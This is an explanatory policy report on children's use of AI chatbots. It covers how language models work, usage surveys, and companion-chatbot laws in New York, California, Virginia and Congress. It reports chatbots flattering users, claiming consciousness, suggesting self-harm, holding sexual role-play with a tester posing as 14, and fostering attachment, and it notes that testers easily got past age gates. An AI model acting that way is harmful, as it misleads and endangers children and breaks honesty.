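# Protecting children from dependence, manipulation and misplaced trust in AI chatbots

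## What children use chatbots for and how chatbots produce their answers

An AI chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language, mostly in text and sometimes by voice. Older chatbots chose their replies from a script written by a developer, while current ones compose a new reply each time. Since the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, chatbots have spread into search engines, social media apps, games and schools, and children now use them for homework, factual questions, advice and company. The most popular chatbots officially bar children under 13, but nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which summarises a survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media.

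Policymakers disagree about whether this harms children and who should act. Some want to bar minors (people under 18) from certain chatbots or regulate how companies design them, while others would leave most of the matter to parents. Their arguments rely heavily on claims about how chatbots work and how many children use them for company rather than homework.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

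Nearly every current chatbot runs on a large language model, a system that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which may be a word or part of one. In training, the model receives a passage with its continuation hidden and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. An automatic procedure then compares the prediction with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the correct piece more probable. After enough repetitions, the model has learned grammar, many facts, and how explanations, quarrels and love letters usually go.

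When a child types a question, software feeds the conversation so far into the model, which calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, the model gives "Canberra" most of the probability and "Sydney" a little. The software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the reply is complete. No step in this process checks whether the reply is true. Many chatbots now also search the web or write out their working before they answer. Both reduce errors, but the chatbot still generates its reply in the same way.

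After this training, a model is good at continuing text but not yet good at helping people. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations and then on human ratings. A rater reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, which scores replies by predicting which ones people would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot until its replies score higher. *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a report from the British online-safety organisation Internet Matters, describes alignment techniques, the wider family of such methods, as a still imperfect way to block offensive content and discourage harmful behaviour.

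One known imperfection is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It can arise unintentionally. If raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time, the scoring model will learn to score flattery slightly higher, and training the chatbot to earn high scores can then make it flatter users far more often than that. Developers can counter this by asking raters to reward honest correction, but the bias returns wherever people like hearing that they are right. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old in Texas recalls being so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. Most raters would probably prefer a comforting answer, and a chatbot can give one without any information about how well he knows chemistry.

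A hallucination is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact. Hallucinations arise partly from the first stage of training, in which the model learns what plausible text looks like. If a fact appears rarely in the training text, such as the birthday of a minor local author, the model may still produce a date in the right format, because a date usually comes next. The way developers score answers can make this worse. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right earns a quarter of a point on average, so training on such scores favours guessing. The false answer reads as fluently as a correct one, so a child who does not already know the fact has little way to tell that it is wrong.

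Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 42% of Americans aged 9 to 17 believed AI can tell true things from false ones, while 35% said it cannot, which the researchers marked as correct. That marking is slightly too strict, because a model's probabilities carry some information about what is true. But children are mistaken if they take a chatbot's confident tone as a sign that it has checked its facts.

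Stored memory and personas make a chatbot seem to know the person it is talking to. The model normally stays the same from one conversation to the next, but the company's software saves notes about the user, or whole past chats, and gives the model the relevant parts along with the new message. If a note records a chemistry test on Friday, the reply on Saturday may include a question about how it went. A persona also comes from text, in this case instructions from the company or the user that give the chatbot a name, a history and a manner of speaking. The model produces lines that such a character would be likely to say, so a chatbot with an affectionate persona may say "I missed you" whether or not anything in the machine corresponds to missing someone. Researchers call such features anthropomorphic, or human-like, design.

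### General-purpose and companion chatbots

Companies sell general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, for many kinds of task. They market companion chatbots as friends, partners or characters. Replika, one of the best known, lets users choose an avatar, a voice and personality traits. According to Internet Matters, Character.AI lets users build chatbots modelled on fictional or real people. Both kinds of chatbot run on language models, but they differ in their further training, persona instructions and advertising. This is one reason why some laws define a companion chatbot by what the system can do.

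The distinction between general-purpose and companion chatbots blurs in practice because children do not keep to a product's intended use. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), based on the same survey, reports that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation. Since that is more than the share who used Character.AI, some of these conversations must have taken place elsewhere, and many were probably with ChatGPT, given how widely teenagers use it. One child told Common Sense Media, "ChatGPT is my friend." The Jed Foundation, an American suicide-prevention charity, and the research firm Surgo Health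 found that 12% of teenagers and young adults aged 13 to 24 had used generative AI for their mental health, and that 69% of those had used tools not designed for it.

For this reason, some researchers have dropped the distinction. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, an opinion article by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in May 2026, uses "social AI" to mean any tool that answers through a language model and has an interface that mimics human social behaviour. The term covers both a companion that role-plays a romance and a search chatbot that opens with "Sure thing!" or shows three bubbling dots as if it were typing.

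### How many children use chatbots, and for what

Surveys give very different figures for children's use, mostly because researchers asked different children different questions. UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* has the widest geographic coverage, with data from Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Jordan, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia. The best-known survey is American and is reported in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), written for Common Sense Media. The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* describes one of the largest recent American samples.

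| Survey | Whom and when | What the researchers asked about | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center (2025) | US, ages 13–17, September–October 2025 | Whether they "ever use" a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai" | 64%; 28% use one at least daily |
| Robb and Mann | US, ages 13–17, April–May 2025 | "How often do you interact with AI companions?", after a broad definition | 72% at least once; 52% a few times a month or more |
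| Internet Matters | UK, ages 9–17, April–May 2025 | Use of AI chatbots | 64% |
| UNICEF | Ten countries, internet users aged 12–17, surveys complete by early 2025 | Whether they had ever used AI, with ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and image generators among the examples | 18% to 50%, depending on the country |
| Common Sense Media | US, ages 9–17, March 2026 | "Have you ever used...?", with a list of kinds of AI | 67% for chatbots; 86% use AI of some kind |
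| Youth AI Safety Institute | US, ages 9–17, published October 2026 | Use of an AI chatbot or companion | 36% at age 9; 73% at age 13 |
| The Jed Foundation | US middle and high school students, October 2025–April 2026 | Use of an AI chatbot | 90% |

The 90% figure is the least reliable as a national figure because the Jed Foundation drew its sample of about 5,500 students from 21 schools and school districts enrolled in its own programmes, and these students may differ from others. Pew recruited teenagers through a panel built mainly by randomly sampling home addresses, and weighted their answers to match the population.

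Use has probably risen since Pew's survey. In March 2026 Common Sense Media found that 71% of those aged 13 to 15 had used a chatbot, and 77% of those aged 16 or 17. It is unclear how much of the difference is growth, because a child who had tried ChatGPT once would answer yes to Common Sense Media's question ("Have you ever used") but might answer no to Pew's ("Do you ever use"). Of the teenagers Pew surveyed, 64% used chatbots but only 28% did so daily, including 16% who used them several times a day or almost constantly. Parents tend to underestimate use, as only about half of those Pew surveyed thought their teenager used chatbots.

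The most confusing gap is between Pew's 9% for Character.AI and Common Sense Media's 72% for AI companions. Pew Research Center asked chatbot users which of six named products they ever used, and Character.AI was the only one sold mainly for companionship. Robb and Mann's survey for Common Sense Media showed teenagers a definition of "AI companions" as digital friends or characters to talk with at any time. The definition named Character.AI and Replika, but said that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could also count. The 72% includes anyone who had interacted with an AI companion even once. Common Sense Media's press release for the survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), called this "mainstream teen behavior".

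Some of the teenagers may not have followed even that broad definition, which explicitly excluded homework helpers. Michael Robb, the survey's lead author, told Education Week (2025) that he wondered whether some of them had confused companions with the language models behind them, though he thought a lot of children were probably still using companions. Robb and Mann's results give grounds for this doubt, because 46% of all those surveyed chose "as a tool or program" when asked how they used or viewed companions. A third reported some social use: 18% practised conversation, 12% sought emotional or mental health support, 12% role-played, 9% treated the companion as a friend and 8% had romantic or flirtatious exchanges.

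The two surveys' results are much closer when the questions are about behaviour rather than labels. McClain and colleagues also found that 12% of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice, although Pew asked about chatbots in general. So 72% is a poor guide to how many American teenagers had a chatbot friend in 2025, and 9% leaves out those who used ChatGPT for company. About one in eight is a better-founded estimate of how many used chatbots for emotional support that year.

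Newer surveys report higher figures. Common Sense Media found in March 2026 that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had at some time discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, including those who did so less than once a month; 13% did so at least weekly. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of 12- to 21-year-olds had sought a chatbot's help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a RAND survey a year earlier. NPR reports that nearly two-thirds of the Jed Foundation's students used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when stressed, lonely or anxious. But only 5% of the children in Common Sense Media's survey said they would go to a chatbot first about their feelings, while 56% chose a trusted adult and 32% a friend.

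Children still use chatbots far more for schoolwork, information and entertainment than for company. Of the teenagers Pew surveyed, 57% had used chatbots to find information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun; one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. In Common Sense Media's survey, entertainment was the most common use, at 89% of AI users, followed by schoolwork at 85%. Homework was the most common use in the ten countries UNICEF studied, where on average 60% of children who used AI used it for homework and 11% for advice about things that worried them. UNICEF estimates that at least 20 million children in those countries had used AI, about 13 million of them for homework. If the 11% held across the whole group, roughly 2 million children would have sought advice about their worries. All of these figures predate much of the recent growth in use, and they exclude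 children without internet access.

Some groups of children use chatbots for company more than others. Faverio and Sidoti found that 14% of teenagers in households earning less than $75,000 a year used Character.AI, compared with 7% in richer households, while richer teenagers were more likely than poorer ones to use ChatGPT. In Britain, Internet Matters found that half of child chatbot users with special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional help said it felt like talking to a friend, compared with 35% of all child users. Nearly one in four of them used chatbots because they had nobody else to talk to, compared with 12% of all child users.

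### Five harms, and why children may be more vulnerable

Five harms recur in the debate over these uses.

- **Weaker independent reasoning:** a child who habitually hands the thinking to a chatbot, which researchers call cognitive offloading, may lose or never build the ability to do it alone.
- **Misplaced trust:** a child may rely on a chatbot more than its accuracy or suitability warrants, which researchers call overtrust.
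- **Unsafe advice:** a chatbot may give a child guidance on health, drugs, self-harm or relationships that would cause injury if the child followed it.
- **Emotional dependence:** a child may become so attached to a chatbot that stopping is a struggle, or that its loss or alteration causes distress.
- **Manipulation or fraud:** a company's design may steer a child against the child's own interests, for instance by inducing guilt at parting, or a criminal may use AI to deceive the child.

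Radesky and colleagues group the harms differently, under the acronym DOSAD: data harvesting, overtrust, sexual interactions, attachment and manipulation, and dependence through compulsive use. Their "overtrust" covers the first three harms on the list above, because they treat dangerous advice and the offloading of schoolwork as results of a child trusting a chatbot too readily. They treat attachment as a bond that a company can exploit, for example by putting a chatbot that a teenager has grown fond of behind a paywall. Dependence is compulsive use, which they attribute to constant availability and to features such as notifications and leaderboards. DOSAD also has separate categories for privacy and sexual conversation, but none for fraud by outsiders. Radesky and colleagues want a "zero benchmark" for sexual conversation in products that minors use.

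The framework describes feared harms more than it measures them. Radesky and her co-authors call it preliminary and acknowledge that research is limited. Much of their evidence comes from case reports and journalists' investigations. Radesky has also received research grants from Common Sense Media, which campaigns to keep everyone under 18 off AI companions.

Radesky and colleagues expect children to be more vulnerable than adults for developmental reasons that change with age. Young children often attribute human qualities to objects, a habit called animism. They may believe, for example, that a stuffed animal is alive. A machine that talks back gives them more reason to think this way. Radesky and colleagues cite a 2021 study, which predates ChatGPT, in which 65% of 6- to 10-year-olds believed that a voice assistant could be a friend and 41% believed that they could trust it with a secret.

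Teenagers better understand what a machine is, but Radesky and colleagues point to their weaker impulse control and critical thinking, and to their strong drive to attach to peers and belong. A chatbot that produces "I understand you" satisfies that drive without social risk. Adolescents also learn how friendship and romance work from the feedback they get, including awkward and unwelcome feedback, so hours with an always available, always supportive chatbot could take away practice as well as time. Radesky and colleagues expect the attraction to be strongest for teenagers who are lonely or neurodivergent, or who have poor social skills or a deep interest in fantasy.

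All this makes it plausible that minors are more vulnerable than adults, but doesn't show how much more. Radesky and colleagues note that adults also respond socially to computers that behave like people, so the difference may be one of degree. They cite no experiment that compares the same chatbot's effects on minors and adults. Their evidence for the claim about loneliness is an MIT Media Lab study of adults, in which lonelier participants reported more emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

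## The case for barring companion chatbots from minors

Common Sense Media and its allies in American legislatures want to keep everyone under 18 off companion chatbots without waiting for long-term research. Their argument has four premises.

1. The simulated friendship is what companies sell, so they cannot remove it as they would fix a bug. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, argued in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) that companions "are designed to create emotional attachment and dependency".
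2. Minors are badly placed to judge the risk. Their brains are still developing, they are working out who they are, and they like to test boundaries.
3. Companies profit from attachment, because attached users keep coming back, so companies have little reason to weaken it. "No amount of profit" could justify the damage to families, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told colleagues, according to Medill (2026), a student news service.
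4. Waiting for proof would repeat the mistake that governments made with social media. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which studies technology for the state's legislature, drew a similar lesson in *AI Chatbots* (2026). It found that companies' voluntary commitments had largely failed and that scientific evidence alone could not produce timely policy.

If the first three premises are right, better filters would not be enough, because a companion that worked as intended would still create the attachment. The fourth premise is a reason for acting early, but not for choosing a ban over other rules. JCOTS accepts that premise but recommends rules on design and transparency instead of a ban.

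### How Common Sense Media tested companions

The campaign's main evidence is a risk assessment that Common Sense Media published in April 2025 with Stanford School of Medicine's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation. The assessment covered Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, among others. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told a Senate committee, in *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), that the organisation's work with the lab used accounts modelled on teenagers. Testers tried conversations about self-harm, eating disorders, sex, dangerous advice and mental health crises. Common Sense Media says that its testers generally play a range of teenagers, from curious to vulnerable to provocative, and draw on real conversations between children.

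The testers easily got past age gates and Character.AI's extra protections for teenagers. Companions suggested that users harm themselves or others, joined in sexual role-play, and claimed to be real and conscious despite the companies' disclaimers. Egypt Independent reports that one Character.AI bot held a sexual conversation with a tester who had claimed to be 14.

Common Sense Media rated the products "Unacceptable" for minors. It recommended that nobody under 18 use them, that developers not rely only on the age users give, and that reviewers look for emotional dependence as well as bad content. It also asked for more research on long-term effects. In August 2025 it extended the under-18 recommendation to Meta AI, the chatbot built into Meta's social media platforms.

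The tests show what a persistent teenager could have got these products to say in early 2025. Because the testers were trying to elicit such replies, the tests don't show how often ordinary users received them. They also don't show how many children came to harm. Supporters rely on individual cases as evidence of harm. Writing in Tech Policy Press, Common Sense Media cited a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after falling in love with a companion chatbot. Such cases are grave enough to explain the urgency, but they don't establish how much the chatbot contributed. JCOTS found little evidence so far of a causal link across the population.

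The tests also only partly support the argument for a ban. Its first premise is about attachment, which adults posing as teenagers cannot measure. Companies could in principle fix the faults the tests did find, sexual role-play and dangerous advice. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said that "companies can build better" and that children should stay away until there are stronger safeguards. A ban should therefore end once companies have fixed these faults, unless attachment itself harms children, in which case even a companion with perfect filters would be unacceptable.

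### Bills that would bar the product

In 2025, California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering a child a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct. This conduct included encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, engaging in erotic conversation, and putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. Few companies could have been confident that their products met that standard. Chatbots generate text by probability, so a developer can make a harmful reply rare but can seldom rule it out.

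Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, he supported its goal but warned that such broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He also argued that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely because it will be everywhere in their adult lives. Instead, he chose to regulate how companies run chatbots, through SB 243 the same month and SB 1119 in September 2026.

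The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), which Hawley introduced with co-sponsors from both parties, is a more direct ban. It would require companies to keep minors away from any "AI companion", however safe. In the version that the Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate, a chatbot is a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also meets one of two conditions:

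- It persistently suggests affection for the user, or engages in interactions in which the user makes emotional disclosures.
- It keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved to be an adult. They could check identity documents or rely on age information that a bank, app store or operating-system provider had already verified, but asking for a birth date would not be enough. Breaking these rules could cost up to $250,000 per violation. The bill would also create criminal fines of up to $250,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering any chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or solicits them to commit suicide, self-harm or violence. All chatbots would have to disclose at the start of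 each conversation that they are not human.

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office. It went onto the Senate calendar in May, and there was no sign of a floor vote by early December.

The original bill would have required accounts and age checks for nearly all chatbots, including those used only for homework, but the committee narrowed the requirement to companion chatbots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, still objects that the new definition is unclear in borderline cases and that the permitted checks tie adults' use to their real identities. Millions of Americans lack current government identification or an account at a major bank.

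In its 2026 session, Virginia's legislature considered HB 635, the Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Act, and SB 796, a bill on companion chatbots and minors. It passed neither and sent both to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science for study. The commission summarises them as attempts to prevent harms such as suicide and to require more guardrails for minors.

### New York's ban on features

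New York has gone furthest in turning the argument into law, but it bans features of companion chatbots and leaves the chatbots on the market. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), S 9051, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, worked on it with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate.

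The statute defines twelve "unsafe AI companion features". With a minor, a chatbot may not:

- present itself as a real or fictional character that is human, alive or feels human emotions;
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure;
- offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals;
- flatter the user or engage in sycophancy;
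- raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
- use health or other personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session;
- deceive minors about its mechanical and non-sentient nature;
- have any other feature that the attorney general identifies by regulation as simulating companionship or deceiving minors;
- endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, unlawful drug or alcohol use, or drug or alcohol abuse;
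- encourage the user to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from others, or avoid seeking help from professionals or suitable adults;
- put user engagement ahead of its safety guardrails;
- produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

The New York law lets companies offer companion chatbots to minors if they remove the listed features, though some press reports have described it as a ban. When the legislature passed the bill in June, Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported that companies could no longer offer companion chatbots to minors. The law also covers more products than that headline suggests. It defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which describes ChatGPT and Gemini as well as Replika. Pluribus News'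 *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* more accurately calls the bill "design-based".

Still, the headline may be nearly right for some products. A companion chatbot that cannot claim feelings, imply a relationship or remember what a user confided in earlier conversations lacks most of what its maker advertises. A general-purpose chatbot without those features could still help with schoolwork, such as by explaining photosynthesis.

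The restrictions also apply to adults until the company has checked their age. Companies can accept a user's own word only if the user claims to be a minor. They must offer more than one method of checking, including at least one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must then delete the data unless another law requires them to keep it. The law exempts customer-service bots and research or technical assistants that cannot respond on other topics, as well as systems that businesses use internally.

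The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Courts can also order companies to compensate users, surrender profits, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

### Where ordinary conversation ends

The law is so broad that it is hard to interpret. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI policy, questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The clauses on suicide and sexual content are fairly clear, but those on how a chatbot talks are much less clear. "Good question" could count as flattery, and "your second paragraph is stronger" as a personal opinion. A tutoring program that calls itself a tutor may be implying a professional relationship.

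The memory clause could work against safety. If a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, the clause appears to bar the chatbot from using that information on Tuesday, when it might be the best reason to respond carefully to an ambiguous message.

Vague wording matters more when a single reply can break the law. The statute covers design features that generate a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction, and leaves open whether each reply counts as a separate violation. If it did, a thousand flattering replies could cost a company up to $25 million. A cautious company might shut minors out, as Newsom feared would happen under AB 1064. Business groups predicted the same result. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) argued that an earlier version "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. Kyle Sepe of the Computer & Communications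 Industry Association, a trade group, warned in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026) of a "chilling effect" and proposed protecting only children under 13. Both groups speak for companies with a financial interest in looser rules, but that doesn't make their prediction wrong.

Supporters can reasonably answer the vagueness objection by noting that the statute lets the attorney general issue regulations, which could establish, for example, that praise for a correct answer is not flattery. They can also defend broad wording as protection against loopholes. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that, as states drafted chatbot laws, technology companies sought wording that would exempt some of their key products. But regulations can't help until they are issued, and companies had about nine weeks between the signing and the start date.

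JCOTS raises a more basic objection, mainly to bans on the product. The commission concluded that separating companions from other chatbots is "not meaningful from a policy standpoint", because the risks come from the underlying technology and design, however a product is marketed. British teenagers, like American ones, use general chatbots as companions. In a 2025 survey that the commission cites, their preferred "companion" was ChatGPT, at 78%. A law limited to products sold as companions would therefore miss most of the behaviour that worries its supporters.

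The GUARD Act partly avoids this by defining companions by what they do. But if a general-purpose chatbot becomes a companion whenever it responds warmly to a teenager's troubles, the ban could cover the chatbots that children use for homework. Companies would then have to make those products colder for minors or exclude minors altogether. New York's approach handles this better because it covers ChatGPT without anyone having to decide whether ChatGPT is a companion.

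Some evidence supports a separate rule for companions. In a study that JCOTS cites, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to adolescent mental health emergencies more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companions. That is a good reason to treat companions as more dangerous, even if the boundary between the two kinds of chatbot is blurred. It is weaker support for a permanent ban, because companies might fix this fault too.

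The age limit is also open to question. JCOTS found documented emotional harm among both adults and minors, and only limited research on minors. It recommends legislation that would regulate chatbot design to reduce extreme harms for users of all ages. According to JCOTS, several states focused on minors because a White House executive order discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but exempted child safety protections.

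## The case for legal duties on chatbot companies

JCOTS and many state legislators would let minors use chatbots, provided that companies have a legal duty to make the chatbots safe. They argue that companies should bear this duty because they control the product. A company decides how hard to train a chatbot against flattery, what it remembers, when it sends notifications and how it replies when a child says goodbye. Parents can change few of these things and can see at most their own child's conversations, while the company may have records of millions. On this view, the law should require companies to prevent harm and disclose what their tests and records show, and should let officials and injured families sue them.

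JCOTS associates emotional harm with sycophancy, human-like design, techniques that prolong conversations, and weak ways of ending them. Companies know far more than anyone else about how these features affect users, because they keep their data and test results private while governments and outside researchers gather evidence slowly and indirectly. JCOTS thinks a similar lack of public data delayed action on social media.

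The weakest step in the argument is the claim that design causes harm. There is little evidence that particular features cause emotional harm across the population, so legislators cannot know whether, for example, limiting a chatbot's memory would help more than limiting its flattery. JCOTS would act now by regulating the features most likely to cause harm and requiring companies to hand over data that could show whether the rules work.

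### Virginia's six principles

In August 2026 JCOTS recommended that Virginia's legislature take up chatbot bills again, following six principles:

1. Mitigate extreme harms for all users. Every company would need a protocol for suicide, self-harm and violence, and no chatbot could pose as a licensed professional.
2. Target design features rather than content. The default version of a chatbot would flatter less, avoid simulated empathy and personal pronouns, and be incapable of erotic conversation. Users would need an account to unlock intimate features, which would be off by default for minors.
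3. Mandate transparency and accountability. Companies would file risk assessments and reports of harmful incidents with the state's behavioural health department.
4. Enable choice. Users could change the protective defaults, and parents could loosen them for a child.
5. Learn from the law. JCOTS would review the data after a year and suggest improvements.
6. Engage affected communities, including young people, while drafting.

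Legal duties that target design work best for features such as memory and notifications, which a developer can switch off. Sycophancy is harder to address because training can reduce it but not eliminate it.

Virginia also lacks an agency with the technical expertise to enforce such a law, as JCOTS acknowledges.

### California's path to Adam's Law

California has gone furthest in putting this approach into law, and it took two attempts. Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025, the day he vetoed AB 1064, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a protocol that stops companion chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content. As enacted, it also required a company that knew a user was a minor to disclose that the chatbot was AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually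 explicit material.

An earlier version of the law would have required regular independent audits, according to a July 2025 California Assembly analysis, but the final version did not. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after legislators made changes that industry had asked for, such as exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

In November 2025 James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, filed a ballot initiative, a proposed law that Californians vote on directly, to restore the protections lost when AB 1064 was vetoed. OpenAI filed a rival measure. In January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Other advocacy groups objected that it would shield AI companies from liability and undermine age checks. After Common Sense Media met its critics in February, the sponsors put the measure on hold and turned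 to the legislature.

OpenAI pledged $10 million to a new coalition to support that effort, and as of April it was the coalition's only funder. Some child-safety groups did not know this when the coalition approached them, and at least two withdrew. Business groups were glad that the matter left the ballot. In a letter opposing the new bill unless legislators amended it, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), they praised the legislature as a place where "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table".

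The bill was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Senator Steve Padilla, one of its authors, pointed to "the consequences of our inaction" on social media (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, 2026). Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

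### What Adam's Law requires

The new law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on what a system can do. To qualify, a system must give adaptive, human-like responses, be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and be able to sustain a relationship across several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. Customer-service bots, some video game bots and stand-alone voice assistants are exempt.

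Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Apps will mostly receive a user's age bracket from the device's operating system, which will collect the user's age at set-up. Where there is no such signal, as in a web browser, companies must meet the standard in California's social media law. The draft rules for that law accept facial age estimation and government identification, but not a user's own statement of their age. Treating everyone as a child would limit adults to two hours a day and switch off the chatbot's memory, so most large companies will probably check ages.

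From 1 July 2027, the statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies that admit minors to assess a new or substantially changed chatbot's risks to children in writing before releasing it. The assessment covers foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. Companies must describe how they tested for these harms and, if they used only publicly available benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), explain why. They must then take reasonable steps against the risks they find.

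By default, a minor's chatbot may not carry memory from one conversation to the next or send push notifications. A session can last up to an hour, and a child can spend up to two hours a day on the company's companion chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The memory rule exempts information needed for the child's safety, which avoids the problem with New York's memory clause.

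Companies also need a crisis protocol that refers children to a service such as a suicide hotline. If a company concludes that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to themselves, it must give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, notify a parent with a linked account, or do both. Notifying a parent is not an option if it could put the child in serious danger.

Other rules cover how the chatbot talks. Companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of conduct, which include:

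- claiming to be sentient or capable of emotion;
- simulating romantic interest in the child;
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support;
- discouraging breaks;
- presenting purchases as necessary to keep up the relationship;
- praising or flattering the child out of proportion to the context.

The first independent audits are due by 1 January 2029, or before launch for a chatbot released later. Further audits are due every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The public will see a high-level summary of each audit. The state's attorney general will receive a fuller summary and can demand the report itself for cause, but must keep it confidential.

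Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost a company $50 million. Families can sue for actual harm, though emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

Earlier drafts were stricter. Summaries of successive versions, published on CalMatters, show that legislators removed punitive damages, a yearly public report by the attorney general, and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to a minor. Without that general duty, the law depends more heavily on companies' own risk assessments, because companies must mitigate only the risks they identify. The law gives families a right to sue over a missing crisis protocol or unsafe default settings, but not over a careless risk assessment.

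### Other states and Congress

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, before Adam's Law and New York's S 9051 were in place. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that these laws have much in common but differ greatly in which products they cover and what companies must do.

| Rule | States |
|---|---|
| Companies must disclose that the chatbot is AI | All twelve |
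| Companies must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm | All twelve |
| Minors receive extra protections | All except New York and Rhode Island |
| The law covers any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with some exemptions | Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska |
| The crisis protocol must escalate for repeated or severe warning signs | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon |
| Companies must estimate users' ages | Colorado; Georgia, in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content |
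| Companies may not offer minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of listed harms | Connecticut |

Most of the extra protections apply only if a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason to avoid finding out. Adam's Law removes that incentive by requiring companies that don't determine users' ages to protect everyone. Connecticut's rule resembles the standard in AB 1064 that Newsom feared would amount to a ban, so a law about design can still push companies to exclude minors.

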